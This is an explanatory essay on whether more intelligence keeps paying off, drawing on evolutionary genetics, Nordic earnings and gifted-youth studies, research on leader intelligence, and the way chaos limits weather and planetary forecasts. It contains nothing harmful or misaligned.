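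Evolution's slowness is a weaker explanation for the limits of human intelligence, because intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants that people already carry. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the geneticist David Reich said that selection can shift such traits within hundreds or thousands of years by making existing variants more or less common. He thinks stronger selection would very likely have made people more intelligent, but he expects that pushing intelligence to an extreme would have serious drawbacks.

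The remaining answer is that evolution's standard of success differs from ours. Contraception benefits many people, but selection would hardly have favoured it. The same mismatch affects the argument from brain size, because people may value intelligence for helping them understand the world, do interesting work or live comfortably, even if it brings them no additional children.

Benefits that go to other people also have little effect on selection. Suppose someone in a band of 50 has an idea worth 10 units of food to each member, but the brain that produced it needs 12 extra units. The band gains 500 units and uses 12 of them to feed the larger brain, but the thinker ends up 2 units worse off while everyone else gains 10. Unless the others are close relatives or reward the thinker, selection will work against the larger brain. Evolution can therefore stop well short of the intelligence that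 would be best for the group.

Selection can also take a trait too far. A peacock with a large tail attracts more mates than his rivals, but Bostrom and colleagues think peafowl as a species would do better if all the males had smaller tails. If our ancestors used their intelligence mainly to outwit each other, its value was partly positional, meaning it depended on being smarter than rivals, and selection could have raised intelligence beyond the point where it helped the group.

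### Why people still differ in ability

Selection tends to reduce genetic variation, because the variants that help reproduction replace the others. Yet *The total burden of rare, non-synonymous exome genetic variants* reports that 50 to 80% of the variation in adult cognitive ability is heritable, meaning that it is associated with genetic differences between people. This might suggest that human intelligence has reached an optimum. Small differences in intelligence near the optimum would have little effect on reproduction, so many variants could persist. *Genes, Cognition, and Communication* mentions another common explanation, balancing selection, in which selection keeps more than one variant in the population.

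Mutation can explain the variation just as well. *The Effect of Paternal Age on Offspring Intelligence and Personality* describes an argument by the psychologist Lars Penke and colleagues that intelligence depends on so many sites in the genome that new harmful mutations arise as fast as selection removes the old ones. If a mutation arises at rate *u* per generation and reduces its carriers' reproduction by a fraction *s*, its frequency settles at about *u*/*s*. With *u* at one in 100 million and *s* at one in 1,000, the frequency is one in 100,000. If a million sites affected ability in this way, each person would carry about 20 such mutations, since everyone has two copies of each site. People would differ in ability because some carried more of these mutations than others, even if greater intelligence were always an advantage.

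The direct evidence for this account is mixed. The exome study counted rare variants that alter proteins and found that people with more of them did not have lower cognitive ability in childhood or old age. That is evidence against a simple version of the theory, although harmless variants in the total may have hidden the effect of harmful ones, and many mutations that matter may lie outside the parts of the genome that code for proteins. The family study found some genetic effects that scans of common variants miss. Lasting variation fits either account, so it cannot show that evolution has reached an optimum. Distinguishing between the two would require knowing whether people with greater ability have been leaving more descendants.

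### Has selection continued?

Researchers can use ancient DNA to find out. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) studied 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. They calculated polygenic scores, which add up many genetic variants, each weighted by its association with a trait in people today. They used the genetic similarity between every pair of people in the sample to test whether the scores changed over time by more than migration and chance would explain.

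The score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations per 10,000 years, mostly before about 2,000 years ago, while the score for brain volume showed no significant change. According to Reich, a co-author of the study, selection on the intelligence score was strongest between 4,000 and 2,000 years ago, at a rate of about two standard deviations per 10,000 years, which would add 0.4 standard deviations over those 2,000 years. If the result is right, selection kept favouring variants linked to cognitive ability long after brains had stopped growing, so the benefits of greater intelligence still outweighed its drawbacks at a time when the argument from brain size assumes they no longer did.

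The result may still be wrong, because genetic studies can mistake differences in ancestry for the effects of particular genes, a problem known as population stratification. Researchers once reported strong selection on height, but *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings* recounts how work published in 2019 traced all or nearly all of that signal to stratification. Akbari and colleagues found an enormous change in the height score before they corrected for ancestry and no significant change afterwards. They also repeated the analysis for years of schooling, a trait closely related to intelligence, using genetic associations measured in East Asia, where ancestry differences should not match those in ancient Europe. The signal remained, and it also appeared, more weakly, when they used comparisons within families.

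Other geneticists are not fully persuaded. Sasha Gusev told The New York Times (2026) that the study's findings "still require a leap of faith". Iain Mathieson found the evidence for selection on single variants more convincing than the evidence for traits such as schooling. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson, 2026) tested 33 traits across several regions, leaving out the population in which the genetic associations had been measured. It found directional selection on pigmentation and immune traits, but could not rule out stratification as the cause of several other signals in Europe. An earlier paper, *Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans*, found that cognitive scores were flat or fell slightly between the Early Upper Palaeolithic and the start of farming. This does not directly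 contradict Akbari and colleagues, who report the strongest selection after that period.

Even if the signal is real, it may not reflect selection for intelligence. There are no intelligence test results from the Bronze Age, and the variants that raise the score today also tend to go with less body fat and a faster walking pace. Akbari and colleagues separated the cognitive and non-cognitive parts of the schooling score and found selection on both, with no significant difference between them. The score also captures only part of the genetic influence on ability, so its rise does not show how much more intelligent people became.

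In Iceland, however, the genetic score for years of schooling fell by about 0.1 standard deviations over the past century. Akbari and colleagues estimate that the same score had risen by 0.63 per 10,000 years, so at the Icelandic rate, 10,000 years of gains would be undone in little more than six centuries. Reich notes that the schooling signal disappears after controlling for the age at which women have their first child. He suggests that selection may alternate between favoring many children and favoring fewer children with more investment in each, depending on conditions. Icelanders with high scores could therefore be benefiting from education while leaving fewer descendants.

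### Rising cost or flat benefit

Even if evolution did stop where more intelligence no longer raised overall fitness, the benefits of intelligence need not have flattened. Imagine an animal for which each unit of intelligence adds 10 to fitness, however many units it already has, while the demands of supporting *x* units subtract *x*². The next unit subtracts about 2*x*, so fitness is highest at 5 units, where the benefit is 50 and the loss is 25. If better food halves the loss at every level, fitness is highest at 10 units and the benefit doubles to 100. A biologist who knew only that the animal had stopped at 5 units could not tell whether the losses had risen or the benefits had flattened.

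Herculano-Houzel found that each extra neuron takes about the same number of calories, but this doesn't show that the benefits of extra neurons flatten, because the calories can become harder to get. An ape that has eaten all the nearby fruit must travel further for its next meal, and it has limited hours in the day to feed. The danger of a large head at birth also stays small until the head nearly fills the birth canal, then rises steeply. Either problem could have stopped the brain from growing while the last neuron added was still as useful as the one before it. To find out whether the benefits flatten, researchers need to measure them separately from the drawbacks, for instance by comparing how people of different ability fare.

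## Whether more ability still pays among the ablest people

For about a century, researchers have compared how people of different ability fare. On average, people who score higher on intelligence tests get more schooling, better jobs and better health. Writers disagree about the top of the range, and some believe extra ability stops helping above an IQ of about 120. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation (SD) of 15, so roughly one person in eleven scores above 120.

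### Earnings in three Nordic countries

Some of the best evidence on earnings comes from countries that tested most of their young men for military service and recorded their later earnings. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, matched the test scores of 59,387 Swedish men at 18 or 19 with their wages over the 11 years around age 40. Over most of the wage range, better-paid men had higher average scores. Above about €60,000 a year, the average levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Yet the top 1% earned twice as much as the next 2%, according to Linköping University's summary of the study (2023). Average scores also levelled off among the most prestigious jobs, though less clearly. The researchers suggest that family advantages and early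 luck matter more than ability in reaching the very top.

In *Steeper at the Top*, Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö (2024) studied more than 350,000 men in Finland and as many in Norway. In both countries, average ability scores kept rising with earnings and rose fastest among the very highest earners. The top 1% of earners scored about 1 SD higher than median earners, who scored about half an SD higher than the bottom 1%. Some men with high scores earned very little, but hardly any men with the lowest scores were among the top earners.

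*On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023), an earlier draft that used only Finnish data, compares the Finnish and Swedish results in more detail. The two countries' curves are almost the same for the lower 90% of earners and differ only above that. In Finland, 29% of the top 1% of earners had the highest possible score on the army's nine-point scale, and the share was still rising with earnings. In Sweden, the share stopped rising at the 90th percentile of earnings and fell steeply after the 97th.

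Terviö calls the difference a mystery. The nine-point scale may not explain it. The scale does hide differences among the ablest men, because it gives the same top score to everyone more than about 1.75 SD above average (an IQ of 126). But the Finnish army also uses a nine-point scale, and the curve barely changed when Terviö replaced it with much finer scores.

The blog post *IQ & Income* suggests that the answer depends on when in a career earnings are measured. It points to separate Swedish curves for men 2, 10 and 20 years into their careers, and argues that average ability was still rising with wages in the twentieth year. Falch and Sandgren (2008) did find, in *The effect of early cognitive ability on earnings over the life-cycle*, that the return to childhood ability grows until a person has about 15 to 25 years of experience. The published version, by Falch and Sandgren Massih, describes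 the data, which cover pupils who were in third grade in the Swedish city of Malmö in 1938 and their earnings up to age 65. But the Swedish and Finnish studies both used earnings from ages 35 to 45, so age cannot explain why their main results disagree. Terviö also found nearly the same Finnish curve when he used only ages 35 to 40.

The Swedish sample is more selective than the Finnish one. Keuschnigg and colleagues, whose account is reproduced in the blog post *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023), started with 670,203 men who entered the labour market between 1991 and 2003. They kept only the 9% or so who had taken the test in years when nearly everyone did and had earnings records for all 11 years. Terviö's strictest Finnish sample had 336,000 men, about 80% of the native-born men of the same ages. Requiring a complete earnings record made little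 difference in Finland, but the Swedish rule about when men started work has no Finnish counterpart. If that rule favoured men who started late, they would also have had less experience at 40, and the explanation from timing would become somewhat more plausible again. The top 1% of the Swedish sample is only about 590 men, so chance could move their average score by 0.08 SD in either direction. This makes the small dip at the top less certain than the plateau.

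Gaps in the Finnish data are unlikely to have produced the steep rise. The army tested only 80% of native-born men, but it tested more than 85% of those who later reached the top tenth of earners. The statistics office also replaces each wage in the top 1% with the median for that group, which would tend to flatten the curve. Terviö also considers whether Swedish business owners take more of their income as capital gains, which wage records miss, and whether future top earners in Sweden made less effort on the test, but he has no direct evidence for either.

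High pay may also have become less tied to ability in parts of the Swedish economy. In *Since You're So Rich, You Must*, Böhm reports that pay in Swedish finance rose enormously while neither the average ability of its workers nor the ability of those at the top increased. He concludes that finance workers were capturing rents, meaning pay above what it would take to attract them. This fits a plateau in Sweden, but it explains the contrast with Finland and Norway only if high pay was more closely tied to ability there.

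### Average ability by income, and average income by ability

Even if the Swedish plateau is real, it does not show that returns to ability flatten. Keuschnigg and colleagues grouped men by income and averaged their ability, which shows how able a highly paid man is likely to be. A return is the extra income that goes with extra ability, so measuring it requires grouping men by ability and averaging their income, and the resulting curve can have quite a different shape.

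Suppose 10,000 men have ability scores of 0, 1 or 2, with few of them scoring 2. A man's chance of entering a well-paid profession is 10% if he scores 0, 40% if he scores 1 and 80% if he scores 2. One in ten of the men in these professions then gets a top job, purely by luck. Ordinary jobs pay €30,000, professional jobs €60,000 and top jobs €120,000.

| Ability score | Men | In ordinary jobs | In professional jobs | In top jobs | Average pay |
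|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,000 | 7,200 | 720 | 80 | €33,600 |
| 1 | 1,800 | 1,080 | 648 | 72 | €44,400 |
| 2 | 200 | 40 | 144 | 16 | €58,800 |
| Average score | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.62 | |

Men in top jobs are no more able on average than men who earn half as much, just as in Sweden. Yet the second point of ability is worth €14,400, while the first is worth €10,800. The ablest men have the best chance of a top job, but there are so few of them that luckier men with lower scores hold most of those jobs. If family connections moved 40 of the men who score 0 from ordinary jobs into top ones, the average score in top jobs would fall to 0.50, below the professionals' average. The second point of ability would still be worth €14,400, and the first would be worth €10,350.

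Denrell and Liu explored more general versions of this effect in two 2012 models, described in the blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*. In one, each success made the next more likely, so early luck grew into a large advantage. In the other, random noise affected every performance. When either kind of luck was strong enough, the most successful performers were less skilled on average than those who had done moderately well.

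*IQ & Income* recognizes the difference between the two averages but still takes the Swedish plateau as a sign of diminishing returns. It argues that if an IQ above 115 greatly raised earnings, the average IQ of high earners should be above 115. The table is a counterexample, because returns there increase and the average still stops rising.

Using Finnish data, Terviö found that men's average earnings rose with ability across the whole range. The increase was almost linear between the 15th and 90th percentiles of ability and slightly steeper above that. Bratsberg and colleagues likewise found that earnings rise fastest among the men with the highest scores.

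This is strong evidence against flattening, but weaker evidence that returns increase. Moving from the 50th to the 51st percentile of ability takes about 0.4 IQ points, while moving from the 98th to the 99th takes about 4. If every IQ point brought the same gain, a graph of gains against percentiles would still bend upwards at the top. Terviö reports that the bend does not depend on using percentiles, but all his graphs use them.

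Some of the apparent return to ability may also come from other traits. The Finnish army tests recruits for personality traits such as self-confidence as well as for cognitive ability. The two sets of scores correlate at 0.41, and earnings rise with both in much the same way. Lindqvist and Vestman (2009) found that Swedish psychologists' ratings of conscripts they had interviewed predicted success at work better than cognitive scores did. The Finnish curve for cognitive ability therefore includes some of the benefit of being confident or easy to work with. It leaves out whatever other people gain from an able person's work, and some researchers claim larger returns for whole nations than for individuals.

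### Thresholds in the general population

*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) tested whether greater ability stops helping, or starts to do harm, beyond some point. It used four studies that followed a total of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain from youth into later life. For most outcomes in education, work, health and social life, people who scored higher on ability tests did better, and a straight line described the relationship well. A curve explained, on average, only another 0.1% of the variation between people. The researchers found no threshold and no disadvantage to high ability.

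This is stronger evidence against a threshold at an IQ of 120 than against a higher one. Suppose ability explains 10% of the variation in some outcome. If the benefit stopped completely at 120, a model that allowed for the bend would explain up to about 0.3% more of the variation than a straight line does. If the benefit stopped at 130, the model would explain only about 0.05% more, because so few people score that high. A representative sample of 48,558 people should include about 1,100 with an IQ above 130 and only 66 above 145.

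Gladstone and Barrett (2023), in *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability*, compared the test scores of 5,858 British people at age 10 with their finances in their forties. Most measures, such as savings, moved in one direction as ability rose, but debt was highest among people with middling scores. The researchers suggest that lenders may turn away people with low scores, and that people with high scores may not need to borrow. If so, the lower debt among high scorers is not a sign that ability stops being useful.

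Happiness may be an exception to the general benefit of intelligence. *An exploration into the causal relationships between educational attainment, intelligence, and wellbeing* found no sign of a bend in the relationship between intelligence and wellbeing. But when it used inherited genetic variants to separate cause from correlation, it estimated that higher intelligence slightly lowers wellbeing. This assumes the variants affect wellbeing only through intelligence, which is hard to verify. If the estimate is right, returns measured in wages or degrees may overstate how much better off ability makes people.

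### Selected groups and test ceilings

Very able people are rare, so researchers often study groups that contain many of them, such as scientists or university students. Studies commonly find that test scores predict success only weakly within such a group. A narrow range of ability weakens the correlation even when each extra point is as useful as ever, an effect statisticians call range restriction. The weak correlation therefore doesn't show that ability has stopped mattering in these groups.

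If the correlation between ability and some achievement is *r* in the whole population, and a selected group's ability scores have only a fraction *u* of the usual SD, the correlation within the group is *ru*/√(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²). This assumes a linear relationship with the same scatter at every ability level. Among the top 1% of the population, *u* is about 0.31, so a correlation of 0.5 in the whole population would fall to 0.18, and the share of variation that ability explains would fall from 25% to 3%. Yet a person with 5 more IQ points would still do better, on average, by the same amount as anywhere else on the scale. Tests for diminishing returns should therefore compare how much achievement rises per point, not how strong the correlation is.

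Test ceilings cause a different problem. If able and exceptionally able 12-year-olds all get every question right on a test for their age, their scores can't be used to compare them. American talent searches avoid this by giving the SAT, a university entrance exam for people of about 17, to children who have already done very well on tests for their own age.

### Creativity and achievement within the top 1%

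The idea that ability stops mattering above a certain level is especially common in research on creativity, where psychologists call it the threshold hypothesis. Many trace it to the psychologist J. P. Guilford. Its supporters cite Lewis Terman's study of gifted children, in which high childhood scores did not guarantee later eminence.

Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, review the evidence and find little support for a threshold. Several of the studies that reported one were small, and they disagreed on where it was. Larger studies did not find one, and neither did Guilford. Terman's children are also weak evidence for one. Some studies suggest that people of below-average ability rarely achieve much creatively and that many people of high ability don't either. That would make ability necessary but not sufficient,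 and more ability could still improve the chance of creative achievement.

The overall link between ability and creativity is modest. Wai and Brown cite a correlation of about 0.25 between intelligence tests and tests of divergent thinking, which ask people for many original ideas, or about 0.40 after correcting for measurement error. The correlation between intelligence and creative achievement in life is only about 0.16, but most of the studies relied on a single questionnaire in which people reported their own achievements, and they left out groups chosen for exceptional ability.

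Since the 1970s, the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) has followed more than 5,000 Americans who got exceptional SAT scores at about 12 or 13. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females four decades later* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) covers 1,650 of them who had been in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning. By middle age, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university and 2.3% were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies. Together they had published 7,572 refereed articles and obtained 681 patents. These rates are far above those of the general population, though most of the group had done none of these things.

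To find out whether ability still matters at this level, researchers have to compare people within the top 1%. A 2005 study by Wai, Lubinski and Benbow compared the top and bottom quarters of a group of 1,975 SMPY participants 20 years after the test. If mathematical reasoning follows a normal curve, the bottom quarter had scores equivalent to an IQ of about 135 or 136, and the top quarter scored above 142. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) reports that the top quarter had significantly more doctorates in mathematics and science, more patents and more tenured posts at the 50 highest-ranked American universities. Both groups were well above an IQ of 120, so if ability stopped mattering beyond that point, their outcomes would not have differed.

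Lubinski and colleagues studied 380 people who had scored in the top 0.01% for their age before they turned 13. By their early thirties, 51.7% of the men and 54.3% of the women had doctorates, including medical and law degrees. In SMPY's first two groups, who had been in the top 1%, the figures were 28% and 24%.

From these figures, the odds of a doctorate (the chance of earning one divided by the chance of not earning one) were 0.517/0.483, or 1.07, for men in the top 0.01% and 0.28/0.72, or 0.39, for men in the top 1%. The odds ratio is about 2.8 for men and about 3.8 for women. Some of the difference between the two ability groups may come from changes over time, because the more selective group took the test up to a decade later, when more women were entering professions. Wai, Lubinski and Benbow's comparison of quarters is less affected by this problem.

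About 14.5% of the top 0.01% had patents, compared with roughly 1% of American adults. Among those who had qualified through their mathematics score rather than their verbal score, 19.0% had patents. Evidence from Finland is similar and covers nearly the whole range of ability. Terviö cites work by Aghion and colleagues in which the share of men who became inventors rose with every step up in score on the army's visual reasoning test, from less than 1% of men below the median to about 7% of those with the highest score.

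Training and interests also make a large difference. Lubinski and colleagues compared the top 0.01% with 586 students from leading American graduate programmes in engineering, mathematics and physical science. The programmes did not require test scores anywhere near that level, yet 26.6% of their students obtained patents. Working hours also varied widely in both groups. A child with an exceptional mathematics score is more likely to enjoy mathematics and be encouraged in it, so some of the advantage within the top 1% may come from interest or opportunity. The SMPY results are good evidence that the benefits associated with ability continue far above an IQ of 120, but they don't show how much of the benefit ability alone produces, or whether each further point brings as much as the last.

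### Leaders too clever for their followers

The best evidence for negative returns comes from research on leadership. In 1985 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed that a leader can be too intelligent for a group. Antonakis, House and Simonton set out and tested this theory in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2017).

Simonton began with a leader whose influence depends only on being more intelligent than other people. If intelligence follows a normal curve, a leader of average intelligence outscores 50% of the group, one who is a standard deviation above average outscores 84%, and one who is two above outscores 98%. The first standard deviation adds 34 percentage points and the second only 14, so returns diminish but never turn negative.

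He then supposed that people can follow a leader's reasoning only if the leader is no more than about 1 SD above them. For a leader *z* SD above the group's average, the share of the group who are less intelligent than the leader but can still follow is Φ(*z*) − Φ(*z* − 1), where Φ(*z*) is the share of the group below *z*. This share is highest at *z* = 0.5. But the more intelligent members of the group, a share of 1 − Φ(*z*), may criticize the leader. Subtracting these potential critics from the followers gives the leader's net support, 2Φ(*z*) − Φ(*z* − 1) − 1, which is highest at about *z* = 1.2, where it is 19% of the group. It falls to 11% at 2 SD above average and 2% at 3 SD.

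Antonakis and colleagues gave an intelligence test to 379 middle managers in 30 countries, mostly at large companies, and asked the people around them to rate their leadership. They predicted that ratings would peak at an IQ of 124, 1.2 SD above the average of about 106 that they assumed for the managers' subordinates. Ratings peaked at about 120, a difference that chance could explain. The decline in ratings became statistically significant above 128, according to the British Psychological Society. The most intelligent managers scored lower on good leadership behaviour but no higher on harmful behaviour, such as neglecting their duties.

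Inverse's title, *Highly Intelligent People Make Terrible Leaders, Say Scientists*, greatly overstates the finding. Inverse gives the managers' average IQ as 111, so few of the 379 can have scored far above 128. The ratings also measured how people perceived the managers, not how well their teams performed, and the two can differ. Antonakis and colleagues quote an earlier psychologist's remark that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand", and cite research on American presidents in which the more brilliant ones performed better in office but won their elections by narrower margins.

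The way companies choose managers may have produced part of the decline. A company might promote someone of modest intelligence for excellent social skills, and someone of very high intelligence despite poor ones. The more intelligent managers would then tend to be worse leaders, even if intelligence and leadership were unrelated in the wider population. Antonakis and colleagues controlled for personality, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

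Even if very intelligent leaders lose support, the loss depends on the gap between them and their followers. The University of Lausanne notes that very clever people can still be effective leaders if they find followers who are nearly as clever. In Simonton's theory, raising everyone's IQ by 20 points would also raise the best IQ for a leader by 20 points. The theory therefore implies a disadvantage to being much more intelligent than everyone else, but no reason for a society to stop raising the intelligence of all its members.

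### Beyond the human range

The most able people in these studies, the top 0.01%, are at least 3.7 SD above average, equivalent to an IQ of about 156. IQ scores rank people against other people, so they have no clear meaning for a mind more capable than any human's. Researchers also cannot safely extend the trend found in humans to such a mind. Suppose the benefit of intelligence *x* is 4*x* − 0.1*x*², which peaks at *x* = 20, and all humans have values of *x* between 4 and 5. Over that range the benefit rises from 14.4 to 17.5 and never differs from a straight line by more than 0.025. No study of people could detect so slight a bend, and a researcher who extended the line to *x* = 20 would predict a benefit of 64 instead of 40. Finding out what greater intelligence would achieve requires studying the tasks it would be used for, including those where the world may limit what any mind can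 do.

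## Chaos and the cost of predicting further ahead

Greater intelligence can be used to predict what will happen and plan for it. But chaotic systems are hard to predict, even though they follow fixed laws. Tiny errors about the present grow exponentially, so a forecast that starts out almost right ends up badly wrong. Better instruments, data analysis and models can shrink the starting error, but they can't change how fast errors grow, because that depends on the system.

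### How far ahead a forecast can reach

Suppose a forecast starts with an error δ₀ that grows at a rate λ, so that after a time *t* it has become δ₀e^(λ*t*). The forecast stays useful until the error reaches Δ, the largest that its user can tolerate. Setting δ₀e^(λ*t*) equal to Δ and solving for *t* gives the prediction horizon:

*t* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

If errors double every day, λ is about 0.69 per day, and the horizon in days is the number of doublings between δ₀ and Δ. Ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024, so someone who can tolerate 1,000 times the starting error can forecast about ten days ahead. Measuring 1,000 times more precisely adds about ten days, and the next ten days require another factor of 1,000. Returns to precision are therefore logarithmic. Each extra day requires doubling the precision, but the horizon has no upper limit in this formula.

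In practice, physics limits precision. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of pinball, where uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. If a player knows the position to a thousandth of a millimetre, the error exceeds a centimetre on the sixth bounce. Knowing it to the width of an atom, which is 10,000 times more precise, delays this to the twelfth bounce.

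The formula also assumes that errors of every size grow at the same rate. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* examines Edward Lorenz's toy model of the atmosphere, which couples small, fast variables to large, slow ones. The smallest errors grow at the rate of the fast variables, but errors in those variables soon reach their maximum size. After that, errors in the large variables grow much more slowly. The formula can therefore badly underestimate the horizon for someone who can tolerate large errors.

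### Lorenz's finite horizon

In 1969 Lorenz showed that interactions between motions of different sizes can also set a maximum on how far ahead a system can be predicted. A storm system 1,000 kilometres wide contains clouds, and the clouds contain smaller eddies. Errors about the storm system double roughly every three days, errors about the clouds faster, and errors about the eddies faster still.

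*The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) shows how chaos can limit forecasting, using a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air in each box as uniform. Suppose the model can forecast seven days ahead. Halving the width of the boxes lets it include smaller motions, but if errors in those motions double twice as fast, the forecast gains only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days. The total, 7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …), approaches 14 days but never passes it, however small the boxes become.

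The horizon has a limit whenever each halving adds at most some fixed fraction, less than one, of the time added by the previous halving. That fraction doesn't have to be a half. If errors grew equally fast at every scale, each halving would add the same amount of time and the horizon would have no limit.

In *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems*, Brisch and Kantz (2019) model an error *E* that grows at a relative rate of *aE*^(−β), where *a* and β are positive constants, so smaller errors grow proportionally faster. The prediction horizon is the time a starting error *E*₀ takes to reach the tolerable error Δ, which is (Δ^β − *E*₀^β)/(*a*β). As the starting error shrinks to zero, the horizon approaches a finite limit of Δ^β/(*a*β).

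The constants were estimated from points on a published graph of error growth in an American weather model. This gave a β of about 0.63 and an *a* of about 0.1 per day, with errors measured as a share of the largest possible error. The table compares the resulting horizon with that of an ordinary chaotic system whose errors grow tenfold every 12.2 days, a rate chosen so that the two horizons match in the first row.

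| Starting error, as a share of the largest possible | Horizon if all errors grow at the same rate | Horizon if smaller errors grow faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 12.2 days | 12.2 days |
| 1/100 | 24.3 days | 15.0 days |
| 1/1,000 | 36.5 days | 15.7 days |
| 1/10,000 | 48.6 days | 15.8 days |
| Approaching zero | No limit | 15.9 days |

The ceiling of 15.9 days depends on extending the fitted curve to errors far smaller than any in the data. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, mathematically imply a finite prediction horizon. Viscosity also smooths out the tiniest eddies in real air, so the series of ever smaller and faster motions stops at some size.

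This may not help forecasters much. In *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024) simulated a simplified model of turbulence disturbed only by the random motion of molecules. The disturbance spread from the smallest eddies to the largest. With values typical of air near the ground, their formula implies that eddies 10 centimetres across become unpredictable in about two seconds, and eddies a kilometre across in about 17 minutes. These times hardly depended on the strength of the molecular noise. No computer can simulate the full equations for air this turbulent, so the team had to use a simplified model, and the result may not hold for real fluids.

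### Evidence from weather forecasts

The estimate that weather is predictable for about two weeks dates from 1966, when Jule Charney and colleagues extrapolated from an early model of the atmosphere in which errors doubled every five days. Later estimates have mostly been similar. A 2019 study by Fuqing Zhang and colleagues found that cutting the starting errors of current forecasts to a tenth would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Brisch and Kantz estimate that forecasts in practice reach around ten days ahead, after gains of about a day per decade.

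Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, measured how the forecast horizon changes as starting errors shrink. They ran a physics-based weather model many times from almost identical conditions, with differences ranging from the size of today's errors to a thousandth of that. Until the errors had fallen to about a tenth of today's size, each reduction by the same factor added about the same amount of time, as in ordinary chaos. Below that, the gains shrank, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. The exact figure depends on how much forecast error they chose to tolerate, and all the runs began on a single date in June 2021. If this pattern is general, the returns to reducing starting errors will remain logarithmic until those errors are roughly a tenth of today's size.

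#### Skill at 30 days, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the two-week limit using GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. They ran forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020, then used the weather that had actually followed to repeatedly adjust the starting conditions and make each forecast more accurate. The adjustments were about as large as typical errors in estimates of the atmosphere's current state.

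The adjusted starting conditions cut the ten-day forecast error by 86% on average. In a smaller set of 61 cases, the forecasts stayed useful by a common standard for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for 33. Vonich and Hakim argue that if small errors ruined every forecast within two weeks, no starting conditions should have worked for so long. They suggest that small-scale errors may have little effect at large scales.

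Nobody could have made these forecasts in advance, because choosing the starting conditions required knowing the outcome. Vonich and Hakim also used a version of GraphCast with a coarse grid, so their result applies only to large weather patterns. The adjustments may have compensated for flaws in GraphCast instead of correcting errors in the original starting conditions. When they gave the same adjusted conditions to a different machine-learning model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21% on the fourth day.

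They investigated this problem in a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026). They also tried leaving the starting conditions alone and adjusting GraphCast itself, using a correction with about 0.5% as many parameters as the full model. Over ten days this reduced the forecast error by 76%, nearly as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting conditions. Allowing a different correction for each day reduced it by 87%. A good fit to past weather therefore doesn't show that the starting conditions were right, and Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that this makes their earlier interpretation less certain.

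In another test, they accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it improved the forecasts of both models. The benefit to Pangu-Weather rose from 14% to 21%, while the benefit to GraphCast from the starting conditions alone fell from 79% to 31%. Some of the original adjustment therefore probably corrected real errors in the starting conditions, but much of it was specific to GraphCast.

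#### Models without the butterfly effect

Machine-learning models are also questionable evidence about the two-week limit because they do not reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors. Selz and Craig tested six models. Some behaved as if shrinking the starting error could extend forecasts indefinitely. Others seemed to have a limit, but it came from numerical noise, which in two cases disappeared when the model ran on a different kind of processor. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four recent models also reproduced the rapid early growth poorly.

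In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. They trained some networks on every variable at every time step of Lorenz's toy model of the atmosphere, and others on only the large variables at longer intervals. The networks with complete data reproduced the rapid growth of small errors but forecast the large variables about seven times worse. According to the researchers, a network trained on coarse data learns the average effect of the small motions without inheriting their errors.

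They found a similar pattern among versions of Pangu-Weather. The version that forecasts 24 hours at a time stayed useful for 9.3 days, while the one that forecasts an hour at a time stayed useful for only 2.0 days but behaved more like a physics-based model. The hourly version also takes 24 times as many steps, each of which can add error, so the training data may not fully explain the difference. Still, these results show that a better method can improve forecasts without more precise measurements, in this case by leaving out detail.

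Physics-based models provide good support for the two-week limit, but it isn't proven, and the results with GraphCast suggest it could be longer. Even so, the range of a forecast still grows only with the logarithm of the precision of its starting conditions. When Vonich and Hakim ran GraphCast from pairs of almost identical starting conditions, the differences between the forecasts doubled about once a day after the first few days.

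### Planetary orbits

A chaotic system can be predictable for a very long time. In 1989 the astronomer Jacques Laskar found that the orbits of the inner planets are chaotic. By his estimate, an error in Earth's position grows about tenfold every 10 million years. An error of 15 metres today would become 150 metres after 10 million years and 150 million kilometres, the distance from Earth to the Sun, after 100 million. Reducing the initial error a thousandfold, to 15 millimetres, would delay that point by only 30 million years.

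The returns to predicting Earth's position further ahead are logarithmic, as they are for pinball, but few plans depend on where Earth will be in 100 million years. How much chaos reduces the value of intelligence depends on how far ahead someone needs to plan relative to the prediction horizon.

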